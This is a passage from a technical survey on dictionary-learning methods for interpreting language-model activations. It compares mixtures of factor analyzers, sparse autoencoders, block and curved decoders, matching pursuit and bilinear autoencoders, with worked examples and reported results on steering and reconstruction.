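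A single factor analyzer did as well as the mixture on RAVEL, so dividing the space into regions added nothing there. On MCQA, it reached only about 35% accuracy, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the mixtures. Restricting Gemma's MFA to its centers left the RAVEL results almost unchanged but reduced MCQA accuracy from 80% to 39%. The MFA therefore needs both the regions and the offsets inside them, at least for answer position.

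The steering experiments used the large MFAs, but only their centers. To steer toward a region, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to its center:

$$x \mapsto (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha \mu_k.$$

Steering with an SAE meant adding a multiple of a latent's atom. The model then continued the phrase "I think that", and another language model rated how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. On Gemma, the MFAs' median combined score was roughly twice that of the SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. The MFAs scored higher because their text expressed the concept more strongly, though it was slightly less fluent on average. Prompting the model with the concept worked better than either method.

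The way the activation is moved matters as much as the choice of dictionary. In a preliminary test on Gemma, MFA centers averaged 0.24 out of 2 when the activation moved toward them, but only 0.12 when they were added to it. SAE latents averaged 0.18 with movement toward the atom and 0.20 with addition. MFA and SAEs also had different target concepts, and a broad theme may be easier to express than a specific one. These results support using region centers as steering targets, but they don't test whether the local subspaces help. The evidence for the subspaces consists of examples, such as the genre loadings.

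### One region or a sum of features?

Fel and colleagues object that an MFA models each activation with one component, whereas an activation in the additive mixture of manifolds is a sum of several features. In their terms, an MFA is a block model with exactly one active block.

Suppose one component represents "Tuesday" and another "March", in perpendicular subspaces, and an activation contains both. If each component has a responsibility of 0.5, the reconstruction is

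$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m_{\text{Tuesday}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m_{\text{March}},$$

which has each part at half strength. The weights can't both be 1, because they express uncertainty about which component produced the activation. To fit the activation accurately, the MFA needs a component for the combination.

The number of components multiplies with each added feature, as it does in subspace clustering. If weekdays and months took eight chords each, their combinations would take 64 patches. Bhalla and colleagues proved a related result for dictionaries of points. If two features are circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, and a set of points covers their sums to within $\varepsilon$, every one of those points is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ away from both circles.

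On the synthetic benchmark, where the MFA scored only 0.38, its overall reconstruction stopped improving at an explained variance of about 0.47. Fel and colleagues then kept its learned subspaces but, for each activation, selected several that fit well and solved for all the coordinates together by least squares. The score rose to 0.88, still below the scores of all three of their block designs. The MFA had thus learned useful subspaces from data it could not represent. This procedure abandons the MFA's probability model, so Fel and colleagues call it a heuristic and do not propose it as a new design.

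The language-model results only partly answer this objection. A region's center plus an offset is already a limited kind of sum. In the "National" region, the center represents the word and the offset represents a context such as sports, and on MCQA the offsets carried information that the centers lacked. But each offset belongs to one region. If sports can be the context of a thousand other words, the MFA may have to learn a separate sports direction for each of them, while a block dictionary could learn it once.

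Tang and colleagues reduced this kind of repetition by letting groups of components share loadings. On face images, a model with shared loadings kept improving during training, while an equivalent model without sharing, which had five times as many parameters, began to overfit. But components share loadings only within a group, so a feature that occurs in every region would still need several copies. Shafran and colleagues also note that an activation unlike any in the training data goes to the nearest component even if it fits badly.

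The localization results are weaker evidence about sums, because those MFAs were given only prompts from the benchmark tasks, where relatively few features vary. Reconstruction of ordinary text is a better test, but the evidence conflicts. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had lower error in every setting, yet their table shows this at only two of the four layers, where the largest MFA had 18% and 35% more error than the SAE. At a third layer, in Gemma, the MFA was slightly better. At the fourth, in Llama, the SAE had almost six times the MFA's error and over three times that of K-means with 1,000 centers. A working SAE should easily beat K-means, so the Llama result probably reflects a problem with the SAE baseline.

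Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger gap at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their MFA explained about 55% of the variance, while their standard SAEs explained 84% to 96%. This gap and the slow improvement from extra components favor the view that activations are sums. An MFA can still identify the kind of context an activation comes from and provide a target for steering, but it is poorly suited to listing the features present together.

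### SpaDE and distances to prototypes

The same choice between positions and directions arises for SAEs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE encoder builds in an assumption about how features are arranged. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a cluster that other clusters surround. TopK latents divide the space by angle, so they have trouble separating two features that differ only in distance from the origin. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, even though features differ in dimension.

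Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned prototypes $w_i$:

$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_i = -\lambda \|x - w_i\|_2^2.$$

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every $v_i$ and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining values sum to 1. Nearby prototypes therefore get positive weights and distant ones get exactly zero.

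SpaDE's units are points, but mixing neighboring points produces flat pieces. For example, with eight prototypes evenly spaced around the unit circle and $\lambda = 1$, a point at 15 degrees has squared distances of 0.07 and 0.27 to the prototypes at 0 and 45 degrees, and at least 1 to all others. Sparsemax gives the two nearest prototypes weights of 0.60 and 0.40 and the rest zero weight. If the decoder uses the same eight points, the reconstruction is $(0.88, 0.28)$, which lies on the chord between the two nearest prototypes. The number of active latents can vary between inputs.

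Hindupur and colleagues report that SpaDE identified concepts that other SAEs missed, in both artificial data and real activations. But its weights sum to 1, like the MFA's responsibilities, so it has the same difficulty with sums of features. In the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, more than the MFA but much less than the standard SAEs.

### Joining neighboring pieces

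After a manifold is cut into pieces, we still have to find out which pieces belong together. Shafran and colleagues link each center to its nearest neighbors and explore outward from a chosen region. One such neighborhood in Llama contains separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. To test how common this is, they took 670 components from the MFAs with 8,000 components and asked a language model whether each one's three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. None did in the other 39%, so following nearest neighbors would often lead to an unrelated region. Without the same figures for randomly chosen regions, it is hard to know how much of the agreement is due to distance.

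Bhalla and colleagues give conditions that guarantee linking by distance works. If every position on a manifold has a prototype within $\varepsilon$, every prototype lies within $\varepsilon$ of a manifold, and different manifolds are at least $\delta$ apart, then linking all prototypes closer than some distance between $2\varepsilon$ and $\delta - 2\varepsilon$ produces one connected group per manifold. Eight evenly spaced points on the unit circle are each about 0.77 from their neighbours, so a linking distance of 0.8 would join them into a ring, provided that other features are far enough away.

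Sums of features also break this condition. The region for "Tuesday in March" borders the regions for "Wednesday in March" and "Tuesday in April". Linking regions by distance would join all the combinations into one torus-shaped surface without separating the weekday from the month.

Even for a single circle, a connected ring of pieces doesn't provide one coordinate for the whole circle. Each of the eight components in the earlier example has its own coordinate, with zero at its own center. The sign of each component's loading is arbitrary, so moving counterclockwise might raise the coordinate in one component and lower it in the next. Recovering the angle would require aligning all eight coordinates, but the neighborhoods that Shafran and colleagues construct link only the centers.

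## Can a latent be a position on a curved surface?

Instead of aligning many local coordinates after training, a dictionary could learn one set of coordinates for each manifold. Every unit would have a gate, a few coordinates, and its own curved map:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g} a_g(x)\, \gamma_g\big(t_g(x)\big), \qquad a_g(x) \in \{0, 1\}, \quad t_g(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{r_g}.$$

The gate $a_g$ switches unit $g$ on or off, and $t_g$ is the unit's position. The learned function $\gamma_g$, for example a small neural network, maps this position to a vector with as many entries as the activation. For the weekday circle, $t$ could be an angle and $\gamma(t) = u\cos t + v\sin t$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular. If every $\gamma_g$ is linear, the formula describes a block dictionary. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the outputs of a linear decoder always stay in one flat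 subspace, while those of a nonlinear decoder can form a curved surface.

The LessWrong essay *the future of interpretability is geometric* highlights the view that many small dictionary features impose a "complexity tax" on interpretation, and that describing positions on a manifold can reduce it by giving a simpler description.

### What a curved map saves

A position on a circle takes one coordinate instead of two, on a helix one instead of three, and on a Swiss roll (a sheet rolled into a spiral) two instead of three. The saving grows with the number of dimensions the shape spans. A number helix with four periods spans nine but needs only one coordinate. The dictionary doesn't shrink, because the map for that helix still has to contain nine directions.

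These counts assume that a feature is either on or off. If its strength also varies, the curved design needs one more number, while a block already represents strength by its norm. A circle around the origin then takes two numbers in either design and a Swiss roll takes three, so the curved design uses fewer numbers only for the helix.

A curved map can also separate features that blocks can't. Suppose one feature is a unit circle in the plane of the first two axes, and another is a unit circle in the plane of the second and third. With the first at 30 degrees and the second at 20, the activation is

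$$(0.87, 0.50, 0) + (0, 0.94, 0.34) = (0.87, 1.44, 0.34).$$

Two blocks could divide the middle entry, 1.44, between them in any way and reconstruct the activation equally well, but the circles allow only one division. Because the first entry is 0.87, the first feature must contribute either 0.50 or −0.50 to the middle entry. Because the last entry is 0.34, the second must contribute either 0.94 or −0.94. Only $0.50 + 0.94$ gives 1.44.

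How often curved maps would help depends on how much the spans of real features overlap. Fel and colleagues expect trained networks to keep spans small, because large spans force features that occur together to interfere. In DINOv3's 768 dimensions, 16 active features with three dimensions each take up at most 48. With 60 dimensions each, they would need 960, so some would have to overlap. If they are right, features with few coordinates and a large span should be rare, and curved maps would improve little on blocks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that the circular features Engels and colleagues found lie in linear subspaces, so they don't show that linear subspaces fail.

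### Coordinates have no fixed scale

For any smooth invertible function $\varphi$,

$$\gamma(t) = \big(\gamma \circ \varphi^{-1}\big)\big(\varphi(t)\big).$$

A dictionary can therefore stretch its coordinates in one place, squeeze them in another, and adjust the decoder to keep the output the same. Suppose a feature follows half a circle and its coordinate $t$ runs from 0 to 1. One decoder might place $t$ at $180t$ degrees, and another at $90(t + t^2)$ degrees. Both cover the same half circle, but a coordinate of 0.5 means 90 degrees in the first and 67.5 in the second. Two training runs could learn different versions, and reconstruction error alone could not distinguish them.

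Blocks have a milder form of this problem. Rotating a block's axes changes its coordinates but not the distances between codes, whereas stretching changes both. For a curve, measuring length along the decoded curve, $\int \|\gamma'(t)\|\,dt$, removes most of the ambiguity and leaves only the starting point and direction to choose. A sphere has no such fix because no flat map of it preserves all distances. Even on a curve, equal lengths in activation space need not correspond to equal differences in temperature or age.

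### One number cannot label a whole circle

Suppose an encoder gives each point on a circle a number that changes continuously around the circle. The difference between a point's number and the opposite point's number changes sign after half a turn, because the two points have swapped places, so it must be zero somewhere along the way. Two opposite points therefore have the same number, and the decoder gives them the same output, which is at least one radius away from one of them.

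A neural encoder can confine the error to a short arc. For example, it could follow the angle for 355 degrees and then run back through the whole range in the last five. If the data cover the circle evenly, explained variance would still be about 0.97, so the break could easily go unnoticed in an average score. For weekdays, the break might do no harm. If the model has seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, the break can fall between two of them. For hue, the break would give two nearly identical colors very different coordinates.

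The same problem affects spheres, because any continuous choice of two coordinates gives some pair of opposite points the same values. One remedy is to add a coordinate, for example by using the cosine and sine of an angle instead of the angle itself. This is what it does to the savings for the curved shapes in the benchmark of Fel and colleagues:

| Shape | Coordinates in a block | Fewest coordinates on the surface | Coordinates needed to avoid a break |
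|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Swiss roll | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Torus | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius band | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only the helix and the Swiss roll still need fewer coordinates than a block. The other remedy is to cover the shape with overlapping pieces, each with its own coordinates, but then we have to join the pieces again.

### SMixAE has a curved encoder and a flat decoder

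SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 to look for manifolds in language models, resembles this design because each of its units, called experts, has a bottleneck of a few coordinates. Fel and colleagues describe its forward pass as follows:

1. Multiply the activation by a matrix, add a bias, and apply a LeakyReLU, which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a small factor.
2. Divide the result among the experts, and use a matrix to reduce each expert's share to its bottleneck coordinates.
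3. Keep the experts with the largest bottleneck norms across a batch of inputs.
4. Decode each remaining expert with its own matrix, followed by a matrix that all experts share.

Only the encoder is nonlinear. The decoder multiplies by two matrices in a row, which is equivalent to multiplying by one, so each expert's output lies in a flat subspace, just like a block's. An expert therefore needs two coordinates for a circle and three for a helix.

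The LeakyReLU is the rectifier that Fel and colleagues removed when they raised SMixAE's benchmark score from about 0.71 to 0.85. Francel had already noted that SMixAE fails on this kind of task. The argument that a ReLU restricts a block to a cone doesn't apply directly here, because the bottleneck comes after the LeakyReLU and its coordinates can be negative. In fact, if $s$ is the factor for negative values,

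$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(u) - \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(-u) = (1+s)\,u,$$

so an expert with enough values before its bottleneck could reproduce a linear encoder exactly. The other change, keeping a fixed number of experts for each input, may explain more of the improvement, since every sample in the benchmark has exactly four active features. With both changes, SMixAE is close to a vanilla block-sparse featurizer. Neither score tests a curved decoder.

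### A hybrid with the variational autoencoder

The hybrid that Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* does allow a curved decoder, because both its encoder and its decoder can be deep networks. It builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent. The decoder receives a random draw $z_j$ from the corresponding normal distribution. Besides reconstruction error, each latent adds

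$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

to the loss. This is zero for a latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is pure noise. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05 contains a precise value and adds about 3.0. Training therefore leaves a latent as noise unless its value improves the reconstruction enough, and this works as a sparsity penalty.

In an ordinary VAE, the decoder has to learn to ignore the noisy latents, and it usually does so by giving them zero weight. That removes a latent for every input, so all inputs end up using the same active latents. The hybrid, called VAEase, instead passes the decoder

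$$\tilde{z}_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\, z_j.$$

A latent with $\sigma_j = 1$ becomes exactly zero, and one with $\sigma_j = 0.05$ keeps 95% of its value. The standard deviation thus acts as a gate, and different inputs can have different active latents, as in an SAE. This gating also removes the need to tune a separate sparsity weight.

Lu and colleagues proved that for data on a union of low-dimensional manifolds, the best possible VAEase solutions recover the manifolds and adapt the active latents to each one. Training may not find such a solution, but they give simple cases where VAEase has fewer poor local minima than a comparable SAE. In experiments, VAEase estimated manifold dimensions more accurately than the SAEs, VAEs and diffusion models tested.

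Lu and colleagues report sparser codes on language-model activations than SAEs and VAEs of equivalent capacity produce, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Because the baselines had equivalent capacity, this result is mainly evidence for the gate and doesn't isolate any benefit of curved decoding. Using fewer active latents also doesn't make them easier to interpret, especially if a deep decoder combines them in complicated ways.

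### A union is not a sum

In a union of manifolds, each activation lies on one manifold, as if every text mentioned either a weekday or a month but never both. Weekdays form one ring and months another, and one coordinate locates an activation on its ring. In the additive mixture, "Tuesday in March" combines both features, so locating it takes two coordinates. One could count each such combination as another manifold in the union, but the number of manifolds would then grow as it does in subspace clustering.

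VAEase could avoid this growth, because its decoder receives all the latents together and could compute the two circles separately before adding them. But keeping the number of active latents small doesn't guarantee that each latent will represent one feature. If $\alpha$ is the weekday's angle and $\beta$ the month's, the latents could represent $\alpha + \beta$ and $\alpha - \beta$, which also takes two latents. Each would then change with both the weekday and the month, so neither would have a simple meaning. The additive formula at the start of this section excludes that arrangement, because each unit's contribution depends only on its own coordinates. The theorem covers unions, so it doesn't establish that VAEase would separate the two features of a sum.

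### Describing a surface by an equation

A curve can also be described by an equation that its points satisfy, without a map that generates them. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that multiply two linear readings of the activation:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j^\top x)(r_j^\top x).$$

Weighted sums of such latents are quadratic functions of $x$. For perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, for example, $(u^\top x)^2 + (v^\top x)^2$ is constant on any circle around the origin in their plane. This is the energy model again, so the value identifies the circle but not the position on it.

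To see positions, Dooms and Gauderis extracted subspaces from the autoencoder's weights alone and projected activations onto them. One subspace contained an off-center circle for the first digits of years, and another contained an off-center triangle for different senses of "new". After training, finding the subspaces requires no activations, an advantage over methods that depend on firing statistics.

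The decoder does not rebuild the activation itself. It linearly reconstructs all products of pairs of entries, of which Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-entry activations have about 16.8 million. Let $X$ be the vector of these products and $B$ the matrix whose rows contain the product weights for each latent, so that $f = BX$ and the reconstruction is $B^\top f$. The squared error is then

$$f^\top (BB^\top) f - 2 f^\top f + \|x\|_2^4, \qquad (BB^\top)_{ij} = (l_i^\top l_j)(r_i^\top r_j).$$

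Training can therefore compute the error from ordinary dot products without storing $X$, though the computation time still grows with the square of the number of latents.

The reconstructed products generally don't match those of any single activation, so the method provides no $\hat{x}$ to put back into the network. The usual loss-recovery test therefore doesn't apply. The method also can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$, because both have the same products.

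### Curved decoders remain largely untested

None of these works tests the complete design at scale, with separately gated units whose curved outputs are summed. SMixAE decodes linearly, VAEase has one joint decoder instead of a separate map for each feature, and bilinear autoencoders reconstruct products. Newer block designs also keep the decoder linear. Chang and Krutsylo instead changed the training, using labeled objects to initialize the blocks and adaptive weights to balance the training goals. In blinded reviews by a language model, their blocks averaged 93.4% for semantic coherence, compared with 67.9% for vanilla blocks trained with the same object losses. So when a block mixes unrelated things, better training may help more than a curved map.

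One can also fit the curved coordinates after training a block, as Fel and colleagues did with the grids they used to steer SDXL. The decoder stayed linear, so they needed no new dictionary. Many different grids can describe the same surface, which may be why their grids' axes had no clear meaning.

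## What do nonlinear encoders and decoders cost in interpretability?

Nonlinearity reduces interpretability differently in the encoder and the decoder. The encoder only produces a code, and the decoder determines what that code means by turning each latent's value into part of the activation.

### The amortization gap

An SAE's encoder is a single learned function that maps any activation to a sparse code in one pass, which avoids a separate search for the best code for each activation. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the computation used to learn the function is spread over all later inputs. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes for a given dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return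 an optimal code for every activation.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that the standard encoder, a linear layer followed by a simple nonlinearity, is not flexible enough to find the correct code in every case where it could in principle be found. The theorem applies when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions and activations may combine two or more atoms.

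Three atoms in a plane show the problem:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87).$$

Every point lies between two neighboring atoms, so it has exactly one code with non-negative values and at most two active latents. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product with each atom and applies a ReLU. It encodes $d_1$ correctly as $(1, 0, 0)$, but encodes $d_1 + d_2$ as $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$. Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the second code but changes the first to $(2, 0, 0)$.

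No other weights work. The first latent, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$, should equal 1 for $d_1$, for $d_1 + d_2$ and for $d_1 + d_3$. Adding $d_2$ or $d_3$ must therefore leave $w^\top x$ unchanged, so $w$ has to be perpendicular to both. In a plane, this requires $w = 0$, and the latent would then equal 1 for every input, including $d_2$ alone.

The theorem doesn't quantify the gap. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. With the true dictionary given, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and optimizing each code separately scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the hidden layer helped only slightly. Sparse coding, which also optimizes every code during training,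 was still more than 10% ahead.

An encoder that gets the exact values wrong may still detect which features are present. In *SynthSAEBench*, activations with 768 entries contain 16,384 features, each a single direction. Supervised probes, each with one direction and a threshold, detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect). The best SAE reached about 0.88. Since the linear probes did so well, most of the SAE's shortfall probably came from learning the wrong directions rather than from the form of its encoder.

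A stronger encoder doesn't necessarily make latents harder to describe. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 small, using a standard SAE, sparse coding, and an encoder with a hidden layer. The hidden-layer encoder had a lower error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and fewer active latents (31 against 36). In an automated explanation test on 500 random latents from each dictionary, its median F1 score was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. The researchers have no explanation for this large difference. The language model that wrote the explanations saw only each latent's strongest activations, so the scores are little evidence about weaker ones.

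### Subtracting one atom at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the encoder with matching pursuit. Their MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. At each of a fixed number of steps, it picks the atom with the largest dot product with the residual (the part of the activation not yet explained), adds that dot product to the atom's latent, and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual. Block orthogonal matching pursuit works similarly, but it selects blocks of atoms and refits the earlier ones.

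In the three-atom example, MP-SAE encodes $d_1$ correctly after one step. For $d_1 + d_2$, the code is $(0.5, 0.75, 0)$ after two steps and about $(0.88, 0.94, 0)$ after four, and it keeps approaching $(1, 1, 0)$. With refitting, the code would be exact after two steps.

The reconstruction error never rises from one step to the next, a property that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits to Mallat and Zhang's 1993 work. Users can therefore change the number of active latents after training. But with a TopK SAE, using more active latents than in training can make the reconstruction worse.

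Costa and colleagues found that MP-SAE explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity in four vision models. They also tested it on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged child concepts with their parents, and a Matryoshka SAE distorted the relations among siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations unless the siblings overlapped too much.

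A latent is harder to interpret when its value depends on which atoms the encoder selected before it. No single direction in the original activation determines when the latent fires, so explaining why it fired requires retracing the earlier selections. Costa and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage because it could give access to features that a linear encoder misses.

MP-SAEs did less well in *SynthSAEBench*. They again explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions lowered explained variance for the other SAEs and raised it for MP-SAEs, but it made the MP-SAEs' latents match the features even less well. More overlap between features apparently gives the procedure more ways to fit a residual with the wrong atoms. Such fitting may be more likely here because the dictionaries had only a quarter as many latents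 as there were features. But real dictionaries may also be too small, and the benchmark includes hierarchies, so the success on 20 concepts did not carry over to a larger test.

### Does the network use what a stronger encoder finds?

Researchers have kept SAE encoders simple partly because a more powerful one might find features that the network doesn't use. The three-atom example supports this concern. Suppose a neuron in the next layer detects the first feature by taking the dot product with $d_1$. When the activation is $d_1 + d_2$, the neuron receives 0.5, the same value the simple encoder computes, instead of the correct value of 1. A stronger encoder better estimates which features went into the activation, but the simple one may be closer to what a single neuron can extract from it.

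O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction too strict because activations result from many rounds of nonlinear computation. That explains why activations may be complicated, but not how later layers use them. Those layers can combine many neurons, so they might recover the correct value too. Testing this requires changing a latent's contribution and checking whether the network's output changes as the latent's explanation predicts. A high explanation score is not enough, because it only measures how well someone can predict when the latent fires.

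### What a linear decoder provides

All the encoders above can keep a linear decoder, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$. It has three practical advantages:

- Each latent contributes $z_j d_j$, whatever the other latents are doing. Removing one latent from the code changes the reconstruction by exactly that amount.
- Each latent has a fixed direction for steering. Adding $\alpha d_j$ changes every activation in the same way, although the network's response may still vary.
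- The atoms can be compared directly with the network's weights. If a neuron reads the activation through a weight vector $w$, its input is $w^\top \hat{x} = w^\top b + \sum_j z_j (w^\top d_j)$, so $w^\top d_j$ gives the effect of latent $j$ without any data. (Many networks rescale activations first, which makes this approximate.)

Block dictionaries keep these advantages, with a small matrix $D_g$ in place of each atom.

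Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, gave up some of this simplicity to let features interact. Their encoder is linear apart from its sparsity rule, but the decoder also multiplies latents together. For two active latents, leaving out squares and cubic terms, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_1 z_2\, c_{12}.$$

The vector $c_{12}$ lets "star" and "coffee" together produce something that neither produces alone, such as "Starbucks". But removing the first latent now changes the reconstruction by $z_1(d_1 + z_2 c_{12})$, so the effect depends on the second latent.

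Across 12 comparisons on four language models, PolySAE's latents predicted labels such as topic and language better than ordinary SAE latents, by about eight points of F1 on average. Reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. In GPT-2, Koromilas and colleagues found 292,361 pairs of latents with a noticeable interaction, in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. A language model rated 70,000 of these pairs, 12% of them as highly interpretable. The other pairs also affect the reconstruction, so a full explanation would have to cover them. PolySAE also steered GPT-2 toward combined concepts better than an SAE did, but these experiments added $d_1 + d_2$ and left out the interaction term.

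*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) added a linear and a nonlinear component to an SAE's decoder, which reduced its reconstruction error by 41.3%. Most of the benefit came from the linear component. Claflin also measured how far the language model's predictions shifted when reconstructions replaced its activations. The linear component alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, and both together reduced it by 51.9%.

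### A good reconstruction from a meaningless code

If the decoder is unrestricted, good reconstruction reveals almost nothing about the code. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers, $a$ and $b$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. An encoder could round both to two digits and interleave them, so that $a = 0.37$ and $b = 0.82$ become the single latent $z = 0.3872$. A decoder that separates the digits can explain 99.99% of the variance with one active latent, while a linear decoder with one latent could explain at most half.

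The code is still useless to a person. Raising $z$ from 0.3999 to 0.4000 moves $a$ only from 0.39 to 0.40, but it moves $b$ from 0.99 to 0. The code provides no direction for steering, and $z$ has no meaning apart from the decoder's rule for splitting its digits between $a$ and $b$. Using one latent instead of two improves the count of active latents but saves no bits, because four digits take 13.3 bits whether they form one number or two.

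A neural network is unlikely to learn this exact code, because the decoder would have to be extremely jagged. But a deep decoder could learn milder versions, and reconstruction error alone would not reveal them.

A linear decoder rules out the trick but doesn't guarantee a meaningful code. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs with 3,200 latents on data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The contributions of their latents are easy to calculate, but the latents mostly don't correspond to anything in the data.

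### The algebra of bilinear autoencoders

The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and Gauderis are a middle course, because their latents are nonlinear but simple enough to analyze from the weights. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, let each latent combine several products of two linear readings:

$$z_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,(l_j^\top x)(r_j^\top x) = x^\top W_i x.$$

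The matrix $W_i$ contains everything there is to know about when the latent responds. Adding two latents gives another latent of the same kind, whose matrix is the sum of theirs. Only the symmetric part of $W_i$ affects the result, so one can write it in terms of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$z_i = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k^\top x)^2.$$

The latent therefore depends on the activation only through the directions with nonzero eigenvalues. These directions span its subspace, and the main ones have the largest eigenvalues.

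For example, suppose a latent adds three squared readings, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^2$. Its matrix and eigenvalues are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 2, \quad \lambda_2 = 1.$$

The eigenvectors point along the two diagonals, so the latent equals $2p^2 + q^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the positions along them. The three readings span a plane, and the points in it where the latent has a given value form an ellipse. If one eigenvalue were negative, the latent would be positive along one diagonal and negative along the other.

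To see what a latent represents, Dooms and colleagues project activations onto its three main eigenvectors. This projection is linear, so it can't bend a straight feature into a curve. But Dooms and Gauderis point out that plotting only the strongest activations can create gaps that aren't there.

### How well they reconstruct

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen 3.5, a small language model. In the atomic version, each latent is a single product. In the composite version, only 0.1% of the entries of $C$ may be nonzero, which allows about 16 products per latent on average. The quadratic version has no such limit and had the lowest error, followed by the composite version and then the atomic one.

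The quadratic latents were harder to interpret than the composite latents. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but most quadratic latents used nearly every dimension of the activation, which left no small subspace to examine. The low-dimensional subspaces therefore depend on the limit that the researchers placed on $C$.

To compare these errors with a standard SAE's, one has to convert the SAE's error to the products of entries, $xx^\top$. If $x$ and $\hat{x}$ both have length 1 and the SAE's squared error is $s$, its error on the products is

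$$\|xx^\top - \hat{x}\hat{x}^\top\|_F^2 = 2s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2.$$

An error of 0.10 thus becomes 0.195. After this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders had lower errors than a TopK SAE at most layers. The comparison still favors the bilinear autoencoders, since they were trained on the products and the SAE was not. The SAE could also use only 32 latents at a time, while the bilinear autoencoders had no such limit. When Dooms and Gauderis added a TopK rule to the bilinear autoencoders, the models needed more than 500 active latents to reconstruct competitively.

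### Latents that nobody hand-picked

The most striking pictures in both papers, such as the circle of years, are selected examples. Dooms and Gauderis looked through about 50 candidates and judged that most concepts were represented linearly, though roughly half also showed some nonlinear structure. They also published the first four latents of one autoencoder, unselected. One responds to words such as "global" on one side and "believe" on the other, which probably share a subspace by accident. Another responds to conjunctions, a third mainly represents the word "if" along a single direction, and the last represents the phrase "at the" along a line that doesn't pass through the origin.

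Dooms and colleagues published six latents in index order, skipping two that fired on almost everything. They describe two as mainly linear and the other four as clusters. Clusters can need several dimensions, so these samples support the paper's claim that multidimensional structure is common, but they give much less support to the idea that smooth curves are.

Individual latents also change between autoencoders. When Dooms and colleagues varied only the sparsity penalty, they agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. The autoencoders learned much the same structure but divided it differently among their latents, so one latent's subspace is weak evidence for a distinct feature.

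Nor do bilinear latents come with a steering direction. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation changes a latent by

$$2x^\top W_i v + v^\top W_i v,$$

which depends on the activation $x$ as well as on $v$. Dooms and colleagues suggest that knowing the subspace could make steering more reliable, but leave causal tests for later work.

### Should the decoder stay linear?

A linear decoder treats activations as sums of directions, even when the features don't fit that assumption. But linear dictionaries can perform poorly even when the assumption holds, so poor results are not evidence that it is false. Every feature in *SynthSAEBench* is a single direction, and the SAEs still did not recover all of them. Costa and colleagues likewise note that activations could be linear sums of features even if finding those features takes a nonlinear encoder.

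A nonlinear decoder can fit other shapes, but researchers then have to explain the decoder. Explaining a composite bilinear latent means examining a matrix with a few important directions, while explaining a deep decoder means interpreting another neural network, the problem dictionaries were meant to solve.

It therefore makes sense to improve the encoder first. Researchers can compare several encoders on the same linear dictionary, and each latent still contributes a fixed direction times a number. A nonlinear decoder would be justified if it matched known features better than a block dictionary with an equally strong encoder, but none of these experiments compares the two.

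## Can a feature be modelled as a continuous transformation?

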